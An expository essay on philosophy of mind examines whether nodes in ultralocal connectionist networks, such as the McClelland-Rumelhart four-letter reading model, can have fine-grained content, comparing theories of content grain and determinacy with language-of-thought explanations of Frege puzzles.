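# Fine-Grained Semantic Content in Connectionist Networks

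## Networks, representations and the question about their content

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a mathematical model made of many simple processing units joined by weighted connections. In the 1980s psychologists built such networks as models of reading, memory and language. They usually describe some parts of a network as representations. For example, an active unit may represent that a certain letter is on the page, or that an animal has hooves. Human thoughts also represent things, and they can differ finely in how they do so. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright but doubt that the morning star is, although both are the planet Venus. In his MIT doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Classical and connectionist models of cognition*, Lormand (1990) considered whether the units of a network could have contents that differ this finely.

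### How a network works

The units are also called nodes. At any moment a node has an activation level, a number that often lies between 0 and 1, and it affects other nodes through its connections. Each connection has a weight. If the weight is positive, the connection is excitatory, so activity in the sending node raises the activation of the receiving node. If the weight is negative, the connection is inhibitory and lowers it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the influence of one node on another as the sending node's activation times the weight of the connection, and a node with several incoming connections sums these products. A node at activation 1 with a connection of weight 0.02 adds 0.02 to the sum.

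An activation function then turns the sum into an activation level. The simplest is a threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, a sum of 0.7 makes the node fully active and a sum of 0.2 leaves it at 0. Other functions rise smoothly. Threshold nodes alone can compute some logical functions, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943. When two input nodes excite one output node, the network computes "and" if the output node's threshold is so high that both inputs must be active to activate it, and "or" if the threshold is low enough that either input can.

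The nodes of a network mostly follow the same rule, so the network's behaviour depends chiefly on its weights. A modeller can set these by hand or use a learning rule. Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between two nodes that are active together. The delta rule, which needs examples with known answers, changes a weight by the product of three numbers: a small learning rate, the difference between the output node's desired and actual activation, and the sending node's activation. If the learning rate is 0.1, the output should be 1 but is 0.4, and the sending node is at 1, the weight increases by 0.06. Backpropagation extends this to networks with hidden nodes, which lie between input and output, by calculating how much each hidden node contributed to the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that learns to sort photographs of faces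 by sex. After each photograph, the procedure adjusts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer, and after many rounds the network may also sort faces that were not in the training set.

All of these rules contain only activations, weights and errors. What a node represents does not appear in them.

### A network that reads four-letter words

Lormand's standard example is the interactive activation model of reading, which McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) designed in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* to explain an experimental finding. In 1969 Reicher briefly showed people letters, either alone or inside a word or a meaningless string, then covered them with a visual mask and asked which of two letters had appeared in a given place. People answered more accurately when the letter was in a word than when it was in a meaningless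 string or even alone. Guessing cannot explain this, because both options made a word (for example, K and D after WOR). Knowledge of words seems to affect how well people see letters.

The model has three levels of nodes. Feature nodes respond to strokes, such as a diagonal at the lower right of a letter. Each letter has 14 possible features, and the absence of a stroke counts as information as much as its presence. The next level has a letter node for every letter in each of the four positions, so an initial T and a final T have different nodes. The top level has a word node for each of the 1,179 four-letter words in the vocabulary, all of which occur at least twice per million words in a standard count of English text.

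A node excites the nodes it is consistent with and inhibits those it is inconsistent with. The node for an initial T excites the node for TAKE and inhibits the node for WORK. Word nodes inhibit one another, since only one word can be in one place at one time, and they also send excitation back down to their own letters. Only active nodes have any effect. The net input to a node is

net input = sum of (α × e) − sum of (γ × i)

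where e is the activation of an active excitatory neighbour, i that of an active inhibitory neighbour, and α and γ are the weights of the connections.

McClelland and Rumelhart set the weights by hand, after a long search for values that would reproduce the experimental results. Excitatory connections from letters to words have a weight of 0.07, and inhibitory ones 0.04. Suppose the four letters of WORK are each active at 0.5 and no other letter is active. All four letters excite the node for WORK, which receives 4 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.14. WORD matches three of the letters in position and receives 0.085, WEAK matches two and receives 0.03, and WEAR matches only the W and receives −0.025.

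At each step, excitatory input raises the node's activation in proportion to how far the activation is below its maximum of 1, and the activation also decays by 7 per cent of its distance from the resting level. If the node for WORK starts from 0, it reaches 0.14 after one step and about 0.25 after two. Inhibition between words has a weight of 0.21, so at 0.25 the WORK node lowers the net input of every other word node by about 0.05, which is enough to make the input to WEAK negative.

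In the run that McClelland and Rumelhart describe in detail, the display is WORK, but the features of the last letter are incomplete and fit both K and R. This is what happens:

1. The features activate the nodes for W, O and R in the first three positions. In the fourth position K and R both rise slowly, and D falls, because one of the features rules it out. A single mismatch is sufficient for this: inhibition from features to letters is 30 times as strong as excitation.
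2. The letters push the node for WORK above zero. No other word in the vocabulary fits everything in the display.
3. From about the fourth time step, feedback from WORK lifts the final K above the final R, since WORR is not a word.
4. WORD rises at first, and then inhibition from WORK pushes it below its resting level. WEAK and WEAR fall together for about nine steps, after which WEAK gains a slight advantage from the stronger K.
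5. WORK settles at an activation of about 0.8. The final K moves towards the same level, and a readout from the letter nodes would very probably give K.

So the model supplies a letter that the visual input left open, and it has no spelling rule anywhere.

The model is old, but it is a serious account of one early stage of reading. Rumelhart and McClelland (1982), in the second part of *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, varied how long the other letters of a word stayed on the screen relative to the letter under test. People chose correctly less than 65 per cent of the time with the shortest contexts and more than 80 per cent with the longest. The simulation gave about 66 and 81 per cent. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the search for parameter values had also used the experiments in the second part. Stronger evidence comes from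 an experiment that confirmed a more surprising prediction of the model, that an unpronounceable string such as SLNT should help people perceive its letters as much as the pronounceable SLET does, because both share several letters with many words.

### Vehicles, contents and theories of content

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, which is the thing that represents, from its content, which is what it represents. In the reading model, the node for WORK is a vehicle, and its content is roughly that the word WORK is present. The two are easy to confuse here. Although the letter K is part of the word WORK, the node for K is not part of the node for WORK but a separate node connected to it.

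In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) defines a local representation as a single node that represents something, and a distributed representation as a pattern of activation over many nodes that, as a whole, represents something. He imagines a version of the reading model in which a group of nodes, all active together, represents the word RUN, and an overlapping group represents ANT. This is only an illustration, since both words are too short for the 1981 program. An ultralocal network has only local representations, so none of its representations has another as a part. The reading model is nearly ultralocal.

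Ultralocal networks are an extreme case. Most connectionist models mix local and distributed representations, and training tends to produce distributed ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, came to represent vowels and consonants by two characteristic patterns across all its hidden nodes, rather than by a single node for each.

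The reading model is also associationist, because one representation leads to another through a direct link between them rather than through any structure they have. A conventional program can derive "Fred likes broccoli" from "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" by applying one rule to every sentence of the form "p and q". Representations in an associationist network lack the structure that such a rule requires, so the network needs a separate link for each case.

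A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as a belief, a hope or a desire, whose content is a proposition. The stock example is the belief that the earth moves, which is true if and only if the earth moves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. Someone who hopes that the earth moves has a different attitude with the same content. Rumelhart and McClelland describe their nodes similarly, saying that a node's activation corresponds roughly to the strength of the hypothesis that the input contains a particular letter or word. A hypothesis can be true or false, so on this description the node's content is a whole proposition. Lormand defends a view of this kind with his notion of a simple proposition.

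A modeller's description of a node does not settle what the node represents. McClelland and Rumelhart name each node after the item it detects, but every activation would be the same without the names. Lormand notes of a similar diagram that the labels beside the nodes are not parts of the model and only specify what the nodes represent. Some fact must therefore make one label right and another wrong.

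A theory of content is an account of which facts these are. One very simple theory is that a node represents whatever normally activates it. This gives the expected answer for WORK, but it depends heavily on the word "normally", since the node for WORD also becomes active for a while when the display is WORK. There are more developed theories. In a doctoral thesis, for example, Shea (2003) defended one for feedforward networks, in which activation runs only from input to output.

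### Why Lormand asked

In 1990 the main alternative to associationist models was the language of thought hypothesis, according to which people think in mental symbols. On this hypothesis, some symbols contain others, much as the sentence "Mary loves John" contains the word "loves", and the content of a complex symbol depends on the contents of its parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks could not replace this system and could at most implement it. In their best-known argument, they observe that nobody seems able to think that Mary loves John without also being able to think that John loves Mary. If each of these thoughts were a single node, a mind could have one node and lack the other, and it would be an accident that people never do. Lormand accepts this argument against ultralocal networks but not against networks in general, because distributed patterns can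 share nodes. He does not expect ultralocal networks to explain all of human thought.

Lormand allows that ultralocal models could still be right about the first stages of reading. In his summaries of the thesis in *Philosophy Research Papers on Cognitive Architecture*, he adds skilled activity, whose underlying processes seem to be fast and unconscious yet sensitive to a vast range of conditions. If some part of the mind does work as these models describe, psychologists will want to say what its nodes represent, and a theory that fits only symbols with parts won't help them. "Connectionist Content", the second chapter of the thesis, addresses this problem. Lormand has since written that his later papers on meaning supersede some of its nuances, though he stands by the basic idea.

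The chapter deliberately deals with a hard case. A node in an ultralocal network has no parts that could distinguish its content from that of another node, so any fine distinction has to come from somewhere else, such as its connections or its causes. The node for WORK, for example, might represent that the word WORK is present, or that the letters W, O, R and K are present in that order. For a person these are different thoughts, since a child who knows the alphabet but no English could have the second without the first. But in the displays the model receives, the word is present exactly when the four letters are present in that order.

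## What makes content fine-grained, and what makes it determinate

"The word WORK is present" and "the letters W, O, R and K are present in that order" can count as one content or two, depending on how finely one divides contents. Philosophers have proposed several ways to divide them, and four, ranging from coarse to fine, cover most of the debate.

### Four grades of content

The coarsest grade is the extension, the thing or set that a representation picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* defines the extension of a name as an individual, that of a predicate as the set of things it is true of, and that of a sentence as a truth value. "Cat" and "dog" have different extensions, but "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same one if, as philosophers suppose for the example, every actual creature with either organ has both. Yet someone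 could believe that an unfamiliar animal has a heart and doubt that it has kidneys. Extension is nearly useless as the content of whole thoughts, because all true beliefs would then have the same content. It serves as a baseline, but hardly anyone defends it as an account of what people think.

Intensions are finer-grained than extensions because they also depend on what could have been the case. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the intension of an expression is the function that gives its extension at each possible world. For a sentence, this function amounts to the set of worlds at which the sentence is true. Evolution could have produced an animal with a heart and no kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have different intensions. "Triangular" and "trilateral" have the same intension, since every possible straight-sided figure with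 three angles has three sides, and vice versa. If contents are sets of worlds, then the belief that a road sign is triangular is the same belief as the belief that it is trilateral. The problem is worse for necessary truths. They are all true at every world, so "bachelors are unmarried", "brothers are male siblings" and every theorem of arithmetic have the same content.

In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) accepts this coarse view, and his account of how states get their contents makes it attractive. A state of an organism carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and the organism would not have been in that state otherwise. The state represents that P if it would carry this information under normal conditions. To be a belief, it must also help guide what the organism does. This kind of dependence cannot distinguish between two conditions that hold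 in exactly the same possible cases. For example, a state that would be absent if a sign were not triangular would also be absent if the sign were not trilateral. An account of finer contents therefore has to appeal to some further fact.

Structured propositions are finer because they have parts. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition that consists of Jason, the relation of loving and Patty, arranged in a way that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as [j[L[p]]]. The propositions that bachelors are unmarried and that brothers are male siblings are both true at every world, but they differ because only the first has the property of being a bachelor as a part. *Why The Traditional Conceptions of Propositions Can't be Correct* (2023) traces this picture to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who thought that a proposition is structured like a sentence and consists of the meanings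 of the sentence's parts. They disagreed about what those meanings are. For Russell's present-day followers, such as Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames, a name contributes only the object it refers to.

Structure separates "triangular" from "trilateral" only with a further assumption. If each word contributes a single property, and a property is just an intension, then both words contribute the same thing. To get two propositions, one must either hold that properties differ more finely than intensions or let each word contribute several parts, with angles among the parts of one proposition and sides among the parts of the other. The second option is enough because angles and sides are different things. Theorists can choose how much an expression contributes to a proposition. They can hold, for instance, that "is a tall young man" contributes one property and that "tall" contributes nothing of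 its own.

No such choice helps with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the old names of the evening star and the morning star. Both name Venus, so on Russell's picture "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express one proposition, made up of Venus and the property of being bright. The two sentences also express the same set of worlds if, as Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s, an ordinary name designates the same individual at every world.

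Frege distinguished an expression's referent from its sense, which contains the way the expression presents the referent, or its mode of presentation. "Hesperus" might present Venus as a bright body visible in the evening, and "Phosphorus" as one visible in the morning. A sense fixes at most one referent, but many senses can fix the same one. Two people can think of Venus in the same way, because senses are not private images. Frege's propositions consist of senses, so replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in a sentence about Venus changes the proposition it expresses.

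The following table shows which pairs have the same content at each grade, assuming that "triangular" and "trilateral" contribute different properties or parts and that "woodchuck" and "groundhog" are exact synonyms.

| Pair | Extension | Set of possible worlds | Structured proposition (Russell) | Proposition with modes of presentation (Frege) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a heart / has kidneys | same | different | different | different |
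| triangular / trilateral | same | same | different | different |
| Hesperus / Phosphorus | same | same | same | different |
| woodchuck / groundhog | same | same | same | same |

Even the finest of these may be too coarse. As Stalnaker points out, "all woodchucks are groundhogs" can seem to express a different belief from "all groundhogs are groundhogs".

Another way to make content fine-grained is to keep sets of situations but add impossible ones, such as a situation in which a triangular sign has four sides. This may differ less from using structured propositions than it seems. Jago argues in *Hyperintensional Propositions* that a satisfactory refinement of the worlds view relies heavily on entities very much like Russell's structured propositions, and that each kind of proposition can then be defined in terms of the other.

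### Frege's argument and the coarse reply

Frege's case for modes of presentation starts from the possibility of rational disagreement about one object. Applied to a single person, it runs as follows:

1. A rational person can understand both "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright", accept the first sentence and reject the second.
2. If two sentences have the same content, a rational person who understands both will not accept one and reject the other at the same time.
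3. So the two sentences have different contents.
4. The sentences differ only in their names, and the content of a sentence depends on the contents of its parts and their arrangement. So the names have different contents.
5. Both names refer to Venus. So the content of a name is not just its referent, and it must include something like a mode of presentation.

Ordinary cases strongly support Premise 1. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) describes a Himalayan explorer who calls a peak "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" when he sees it from Nepal, and is later surprised to learn that they are the same mountain. (The real Gaurishankar is a different mountain, but this does not affect the point.) Quine calls the discovery "painfully empirical, not lexicographic". The explorer had made no mistake in logic, and he could not have learned from a dictionary that the two names referred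 to one mountain.

Russell's followers usually reject premise 2, saying that a person can believe one proposition in two ways without noticing that it is the same proposition. Jerry Fodor similarly attributes the difference to the thinker's mental symbols rather than to the content.

Stalnaker does not think that the difference can lie only in how people store or express what they believe. In his example, Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. He says so when asked, and he goes to Liverpool when he wants a short trip and doesn't care which of the two cities he visits. If he turned out to have a mental map and no sentence-like structure with this content, it would be absurd to conclude that he never had the belief. The difference also cannot lie in what people are disposed to say. A solitary Martian who calculates and forms hypotheses but never communicates could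 have worked out that 17 is prime without yet having proved that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight angle, although both are necessary truths.

On the coarse view, the person in Frege's argument lacks information about what her own words or representations stand for. The view therefore denies that she fully understands both sentences, which premise 1 requires her to do. Whether Hesperus is Phosphorus is a matter of astronomy, but Stalnaker argues that one piece of information can be about both astronomy and what words stand for. If someone says "John is under the bed" and the hearer doesn't know which of two Johns is meant, the hearer learns something about who is under the bed without knowing exactly what the speaker said. Likewise, what "Phosphorus" refers to depends on how the solar system is arranged, at least if causal chains link names to their bearers, so a person who learns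 that Hesperus is Phosphorus learns something about both the solar system and the name. The representations need not be public words, since some of a thinker's internal representations may be about other internal representations.

He also gives an example from mathematics, in which a child grows up in a community that counts in base eight, where "ten" means eight. The child believes what he would express as "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In ordinary notation this is 22 × 64 = 1,408, but it seems wrong to say the child believes that, so the child's belief appears to be partly about numerals.

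*Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) shows how much the coarse view has to explain in this way. Suppose Q follows necessarily from P. Then "P and Q" is true at exactly the worlds where P is true, so whoever believes P believes P and Q, and therefore believes Q. A necessary truth follows from anything, so everyone who has any beliefs believes every mathematical truth. Everything follows from a necessary falsehood, so anyone who believed a false mathematical claim would believe everything, which means nobody has ever believed one. To avoid saying that someone who has never considered Fermat's last theorem believes it, Stalnaker takes the statement that she does not believe the theorem to mean that she does not believe a certain sentence is true. The sentence is not necessarily true, because it could have meant something else.

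Speaks objects that she may well believe that the sentence means what it does. Since Fermat's theorem is necessarily true, that belief entails that the sentence is true. By the reasoning above, she must then believe that the sentence is true, and the problem returns. The coarse reply seems able to avoid this only by denying that she knows what the sentence means. That is tolerable for the names of Venus, since someone who thinks there are two planets is missing a fact about what the names refer to. It is much less plausible for Fermat's theorem, which a schoolchild can understand word by word.

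Stalnaker's reply also does little to explain how a network like the reading model could have fine-grained content. It recovers fine distinctions only for a thinker who has information about representations and what they stand for. No node in the model carries information about what another node represents, so even if Stalnaker is right about people, the contents of these nodes would be no finer than sets of possible situations.

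### Grain and determinacy

The grain of content is how finely the candidate contents differ. Even after choosing a grade of content, it may still be unclear whether any fact gives a particular representation one content of that grade rather than another, which is the question of determinacy.

The classic problem about determinacy comes from Quine. A linguist is studying an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. The speakers assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is. The natural translation is "rabbit", but the speakers would assent on exactly the same occasions if the word applied to undetached parts of rabbits or to brief stages of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one and to a stage of one.

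The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. "Yes" would suggest rabbits and "no" would suggest parts. But she has to know which native expression means "is the same as". If the expression she uses means "belongs to the same rabbit as", speakers who are talking about parts will also say yes. Other tests have the same weakness. Speakers might refuse to call anything on a brown rabbit with a white foot a "white gavagai". This suggests that they mean whole rabbits, since the foot is a white part, but their word for "white" could instead apply only to parts of white rabbits. For Quine, the linguist has to translate all these expressions together, and more than one combination of translations fits what the speakers say.

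This shows that speakers' dispositions to assent and dissent do not determine what the word applies to. Other facts might still determine it, such as facts about what causes the speakers' mental states or how those states work.

The example also shows why we should distinguish grain from determinacy. "A rabbit is there" and "an undetached rabbit part is there" are true in the same possible situations. If contents are sets of situations, the two sentences give only one candidate for the content of "Gavagai", and the speakers' dispositions may well select it. Quine himself allows that "Gavagai", used as a whole sentence, can be translated as "a rabbit is there". In that case the sentence's content is coarse-grained and determinate. If contents are structured propositions, there are two candidates, one containing the property of being a rabbit and the other the property of being an undetached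 part of a rabbit. Assent and dissent do not decide between them, so if nothing else does, the content is fine-grained and indeterminate.

Even coarse-grained content can be indeterminate. The extension of the term "gavagai" might be the set of rabbits or the set of undetached rabbit parts. These sets differ, since a rabbit's foot belongs only to the second, but speakers' assent to the term is compatible with both.

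The question of whether a state represents something as triangular or as trilateral may have no answer, for one of two reasons. If contents are sets of possible worlds, the two descriptions give the same content, so the question doesn't distinguish two options. If contents are finer-grained than that, the descriptions give different contents, but perhaps no fact determines which one the state has.

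Facts about the inside of a system can also leave several candidate contents. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, remarks that one can easily permute the contents of many representations without changing any of their roles in inference. In the reading model, for example, if we exchange K and R in all the labels, the node for a final K becomes the node for a final R, and the node for WORK becomes the node for WOKR. Each letter node still excites the nodes for strings with that letter in that position and inhibits the others, so the new labels fit the links between letters and words as well as the old ones did. They are wrong only because of what is on the page when the nodes become active. Chalmers favours a two-stage theory in which simple representations, such as perceptual ones, get their contents from something other than inference, and inference then fixes the contents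 of the rest.

### What a node for RUN might represent

Suppose that a version of the reading model for three-letter words has a single node for RUN, which three letter nodes excite. When someone shows it a printed RUN, the node becomes active. It could be representing any of the following:

- that the word RUN is present;
- that the letters R, U and N are present in that order;
- that a certain shape is on the page;
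- that a certain pattern of light is reaching the eye.

All four candidates are true together in the displays that the model receives, but not in every possible situation. PRUNE contains the three letters in order but not the word RUN. The same letters in lower case have another shape. A shape remains on the page when the room is dark, and a screen can produce the same light without a page. The four candidates therefore differ even as sets of possible worlds. The problem this list raises is determinacy, and even a theory with very coarse contents would have to solve it.

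Grain matters once the candidates are described more carefully, and how fine the contents need to be depends partly on what a word is. Two candidates are "the word RUN is present" and "the letters R, U and N are present in that order, with nothing on either side". If a word is just a string of letters that stands by itself, these are true in the same possible worlds, and only structured propositions could distinguish them. One proposition would have the word as a single part, and the other would have the three letters among its parts. If a word also has to belong to a language, sets of possible worlds are enough to distinguish them, because the string RUN could exist in a world where no language had such a word.

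Modes of presentation can matter too. A child may know "run" from speech and recognise the printed RUN from a book, but not realise that they are the same word. She could then believe that the word she recognises by sight is on the page while doubting that the word she knows by ear is there. The reading model receives only print and has one node for the word, so it cannot represent the word in two separate ways as the child does.

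To choose among the four candidates on the list, one would first have to know how the node responds in situations that fit some of them but not others. If it stayed inactive when the letters were in lower case, that would be evidence for the shape and against the letters. But the node's responses do not determine its content by themselves. If the node becomes slightly active when the display is RUG, it does not follow that it represents that either RUN or RUG is present. The theory has to specify which responses are mistakes. Stalnaker's appeal to normal conditions is meant to do this, and he treats the question of what those conditions are as empirical. If they are just the conditions under which the model is shown clearly printed capitals, they don't help, because the active node then carries information about the word, the letters, the shape and the light. Causal and functional theories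 add further requirements, which do not all favour the same candidate.

If candidate contents are true in exactly the same possible situations, no further display could distinguish between them. Something else would have to, such as the links that the RUN node receives from the nodes for R, U and N.

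## How a language of thought distinguishes contents

Two beliefs can be true in the same situations and still differ in how the mind encodes them. Jerry Fodor, who revived the language of thought hypothesis in the 1970s, argued that having two mental symbols for Venus lets someone believe that Hesperus is bright while doubting that Phosphorus is. On his later view, the two symbols have the same content, so thoughts can differ even when their contents do not.

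### Symbols that have other symbols as parts

Lormand defines the hypothesis in two steps. The first is representationalism, the claim that a propositional attitude is typically a computational relation between a thinker and a mental symbol that represents the proposition. Computation here is roughly the use of representations as premises or conclusions of inferences. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. Someone who believes that the earth moves has a symbol with that content in their "belief box", and someone who hopes that it moves has such a symbol in another box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, each box is only a placeholder for the functional role that distinguishes one attitude from another.

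The second step is that some of these symbols are complex. Lormand sets two conditions for this:

- A complex symbol has other symbols as literal parts, in space or in time, as a written or spoken sentence has words.
- Its content depends on the contents of those parts.

"John ran" is a constituent of "John ran and Mary jumped", but "ran and Mary" isn't, because it has no meaning of its own. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor stressed that the mental state is complex, not merely the proposition. A single unstructured node could represent the complex proposition that P and Q. But on Fodor's hypothesis, someone who intends that P and Q has a symbol in her intention box with two parts, one of the type she would have there if she intended only P and one of the type she would have there if she intended only Q.

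Accounts of the language of thought differ on whether a representation's parts must be physically present in it. Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* (1997) that they need not be, and that a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics and its processes are sensitive to that structure. An ultralocal network has no language of thought on either definition, because its nodes have no constituents of any kind.

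The hypothesis allows for many simple symbols. Lormand notes that the systems for smell or movement could lack complex symbols, as long as the mind has enough complex symbols elsewhere. He suggests that a thinker's complex mental symbols should be able to express whatever she can understand in complex natural-language expressions.

Not everything that guides a system needs its own symbol. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early", although it contains no such instruction. Fodor replied that a mental process needs explicit symbols only for attitudes that occur as episodes in the process and have causal effects. Rules can be implicit in how the system works, as knowledge of spelling is implicit in the weights of the reading model.

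### One content, two symbols

According to Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) aims to reconcile a computational account of the mind with a theory on which content consists only of causal or lawlike relations to the world. On such a theory, two symbols that stand in the right relation to Venus have the same content, no matter how differently the thinker uses them.

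Fodor attributes the difference to the symbols themselves. In *Concepts* (1998), he treats a concept as having two components. *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles* (Aydede, 1998) represents them as an ordered pair of a denotation and a type of vehicle. The two concepts of Venus are then (Venus, HESPERUS) and (Venus, PHOSPHORUS), where the capitals stand for mental symbols. Fodor calls the second component a mode of presentation, but unlike one of Frege's senses, it does not have to determine the referent, so the symbol HESPERUS need not describe Venus.

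The explanation relies on the fact that mental processes respond to the form of symbols and not to what they refer to. Suppose someone's belief box contains these two sentences:

HESPERUS IS BRIGHT

IF PHOSPHORUS IS BRIGHT, THE SKY IS CLEAR

Suppose a thinker has two sentences in her language of thought, HESPERUS IS BRIGHT and IF PHOSPHORUS IS BRIGHT, THE SKY IS CLEAR. One rule adds the consequent of a conditional when its antecedent is also present. The rule doesn't apply yet, because HESPERUS IS BRIGHT does not match the antecedent. Then she learns some astronomy and adds HESPERUS IS PHOSPHORUS. A second rule, which substitutes one name for the other when an identity sentence is present, produces PHOSPHORUS IS BRIGHT. Now the first rule applies, and she concludes that the sky is clear. If content is just reference, what she learned has the same content as the triviality that Venus is Venus,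 but it changes what she can infer.

Fodor rejects the second premise of Frege's argument. A rational person can accept one sentence and reject the other because the sentences correspond to different mental symbols, and she cannot work out by logic alone that the symbols have the same referent.

Some pairs of symbols also differ in structure. Georges Rey, reviewing Susan Schneider's *The Language of Thought* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists this among several strategies Fodor used for Frege cases. WATER may be a simple symbol, while H2O contains symbols for hydrogen and oxygen, so a child can have WATER without having HYDROGEN, but nobody can have H2O without HYDROGEN. Structure also affects what a thinker can readily infer. A rule that works on a symbol's parts can take a thinker from THE GLASS CONTAINS H2O to THE GLASS CONTAINS HYDROGEN, but getting there from THE GLASS CONTAINS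 WATER requires the further belief that water is H2O.

A second strategy applies to predicates such as "has a heart" and "has kidneys". If predicates refer to properties rather than to sets of actual things, thoughts containing these two predicates already differ in reference, so a difference in symbols isn't needed to distinguish them.

Neither strategy distinguishes HESPERUS from PHOSPHORUS, because they have the same referent and, if they are simple, no structure. For cases like this, Rey points to Fodor's suggestion in *LOT 2* (2008) that the symbols differ in their physical realisation within one person's head. Here the hypothesis contributes only the claim that there are two types of simple symbol, which mental processes can distinguish.

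### Why two nodes might do as well

If the explanation of this case doesn't depend on the structure of symbols, it apparently also applies to a network without structured symbols. Lormand classifies the nodes of an ultralocal network as syntactically simple symbols. Such a network could have two nodes, A and B, that both represent that Venus is bright. Evening sightings activate A and morning sightings activate B. The two nodes are not connected, and each excites different nodes further on. A can therefore be active while B is inactive, just as a person can have one sentence in her belief box without the other. If having two vehicles with the same content explains the person's state of mind, it should explain the network's too.

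To get a Frege case, A and B have to be different types of representation, not just two physical units. A network might contain two nodes that have exactly the same connections and become active on the same occasions, and these would be more like two printed copies of one word than like two names. The obvious candidates for what makes A and B different types are their different causes and connections. But a defender of the language of thought must also explain what makes HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS different types.

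The defender can say that structure makes a difference across many thoughts. HESPERUS is a part of every belief the thinker has about Venus under that name. Suppose she has 20 beliefs about Hesperus and 20 different ones about Phosphorus. When she learns that they are the same planet, one identity sentence and one general rule are enough to carry all 40 over to the other name. An ultralocal network has a separate node for each belief, so it would need 40 new links, one for each transfer, as well as nodes for all the new beliefs. The 20 Hesperus nodes would also have no part in common that made them all thoughts of Venus in the same way.

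That is a substantial advantage for structured symbols as an account of human thought, but it does not show that structure is what makes a given pair of thoughts differ.

Rey put the demand on rivals more generally in *An Explanatory Budget for Connectionism and Eliminativism* (1991). He observes that people who announce a new theory seldom stress that it should also handle the successes of the old one. His budget is a list of facts about propositional attitudes that a replacement for the language of thought must explain, and their fine grain is one of them. In his review of Schneider he gives a short list of the same kind:

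- Thought is productive, which means that there is no evident limit to the number of different thoughts a person can have.
- It is systematic, in that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have related ones.
- Thoughts cause behaviour and other thoughts.
- People reason well in some ways and badly in others.
- Thought is hyperintensional, which means that two thoughts can differ even though they are true in all the same possible situations.

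A language of thought offers a unified explanation of these facts. Parts combine to form new thoughts, and the same parts can combine in other ways. Symbols can be causes because they are physical items. A symbol's form can explain a valid inference, and it can also explain why someone misses a conclusion that another way of representing the same facts would have made obvious. Having two nodes for Venus explains only the last of these facts, or perhaps the last and the causal one.

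How much this counts against ultralocal networks depends on what they are meant to explain. A theory of all human thought has to explain everything on Rey's list, but a theory of the first stages of reading does not, because nobody needs to combine letter detectors into indefinitely many thoughts. Lormand can therefore accept Rey's list and still ask what the nodes in a theory of early reading represent.

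### Paderewski

If the difference between two thoughts lies in their symbols, a rational person who thinks of one thing in two ways must have two symbols for it. Saul Kripke described a case in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) where public language provides only one. Peter learns that a famous pianist is called "Paderewski", and concludes that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are ever musical, so he assumes that this is someone else and concludes that Paderewski had no musical talent. Both were the same man, Ignacy Paderewski, a pianist who was also prime minister of Poland.

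Peter has made no mistake in logic. But if his mental symbols correspond one to one to English words, his belief box contains both PADEREWSKI HAD TALENT and PADEREWSKI HAD NO TALENT, a contradiction he should be able to notice just by comparing the two sentences.

A defender can reply that mental symbols don't have to correspond to English words in this way. Peter has two symbols, PADEREWSKI-1 for the pianist and PADEREWSKI-2 for the statesman, and pronounces them alike. His beliefs are then no more contradictory in form than those of someone who accepts "Hesperus is bright" and rejects "Phosphorus is bright". This reply seems right, though limited, and it doesn't require the two symbols to differ in content. A network could likewise use two separate nodes for Paderewski.

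A defender of the language of thought must say why Peter has two symbols. If he has two only because he reasons as though there were two men, then having two symbols does not explain why he reasons that way. The defender needs some other fact that settles how many symbols Peter has. Within one person's brain, physical facts might settle it. Peter might keep information about the pianist in one store and information about the statesman in another, with separate physical tags. But nobody has found such tags, and we could not tell from the tags alone when another person has the same two symbols as Peter.

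### When two people have the same symbol

Explanations of behaviour often cover several people at once. In Aydede's example, a group of people in danger run in a certain direction because they believe Superman is there. They would not have run if they had believed only that Clark Kent was there, even though Superman is Clark Kent. The generalisation "people feel safer when they believe that Superman is near" is true in the story, but it becomes false if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent". If the difference between the two beliefs lies in symbols, these people seem to need symbols of the same type.

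Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, considers three ways of deciding whether symbols in two heads are of the same type.

Classifying the symbols of a language of thought by what they refer to doesn't help with Frege cases, because it makes SUPERMAN and CLARK KENT the same symbol. Classifying them by their physical properties would require everyone who believes that snow is white to have neurons in the same physical arrangement for that belief, which is very unlikely. A common mental alphabet has the same problem if its letters are supposed to have common physical shapes.

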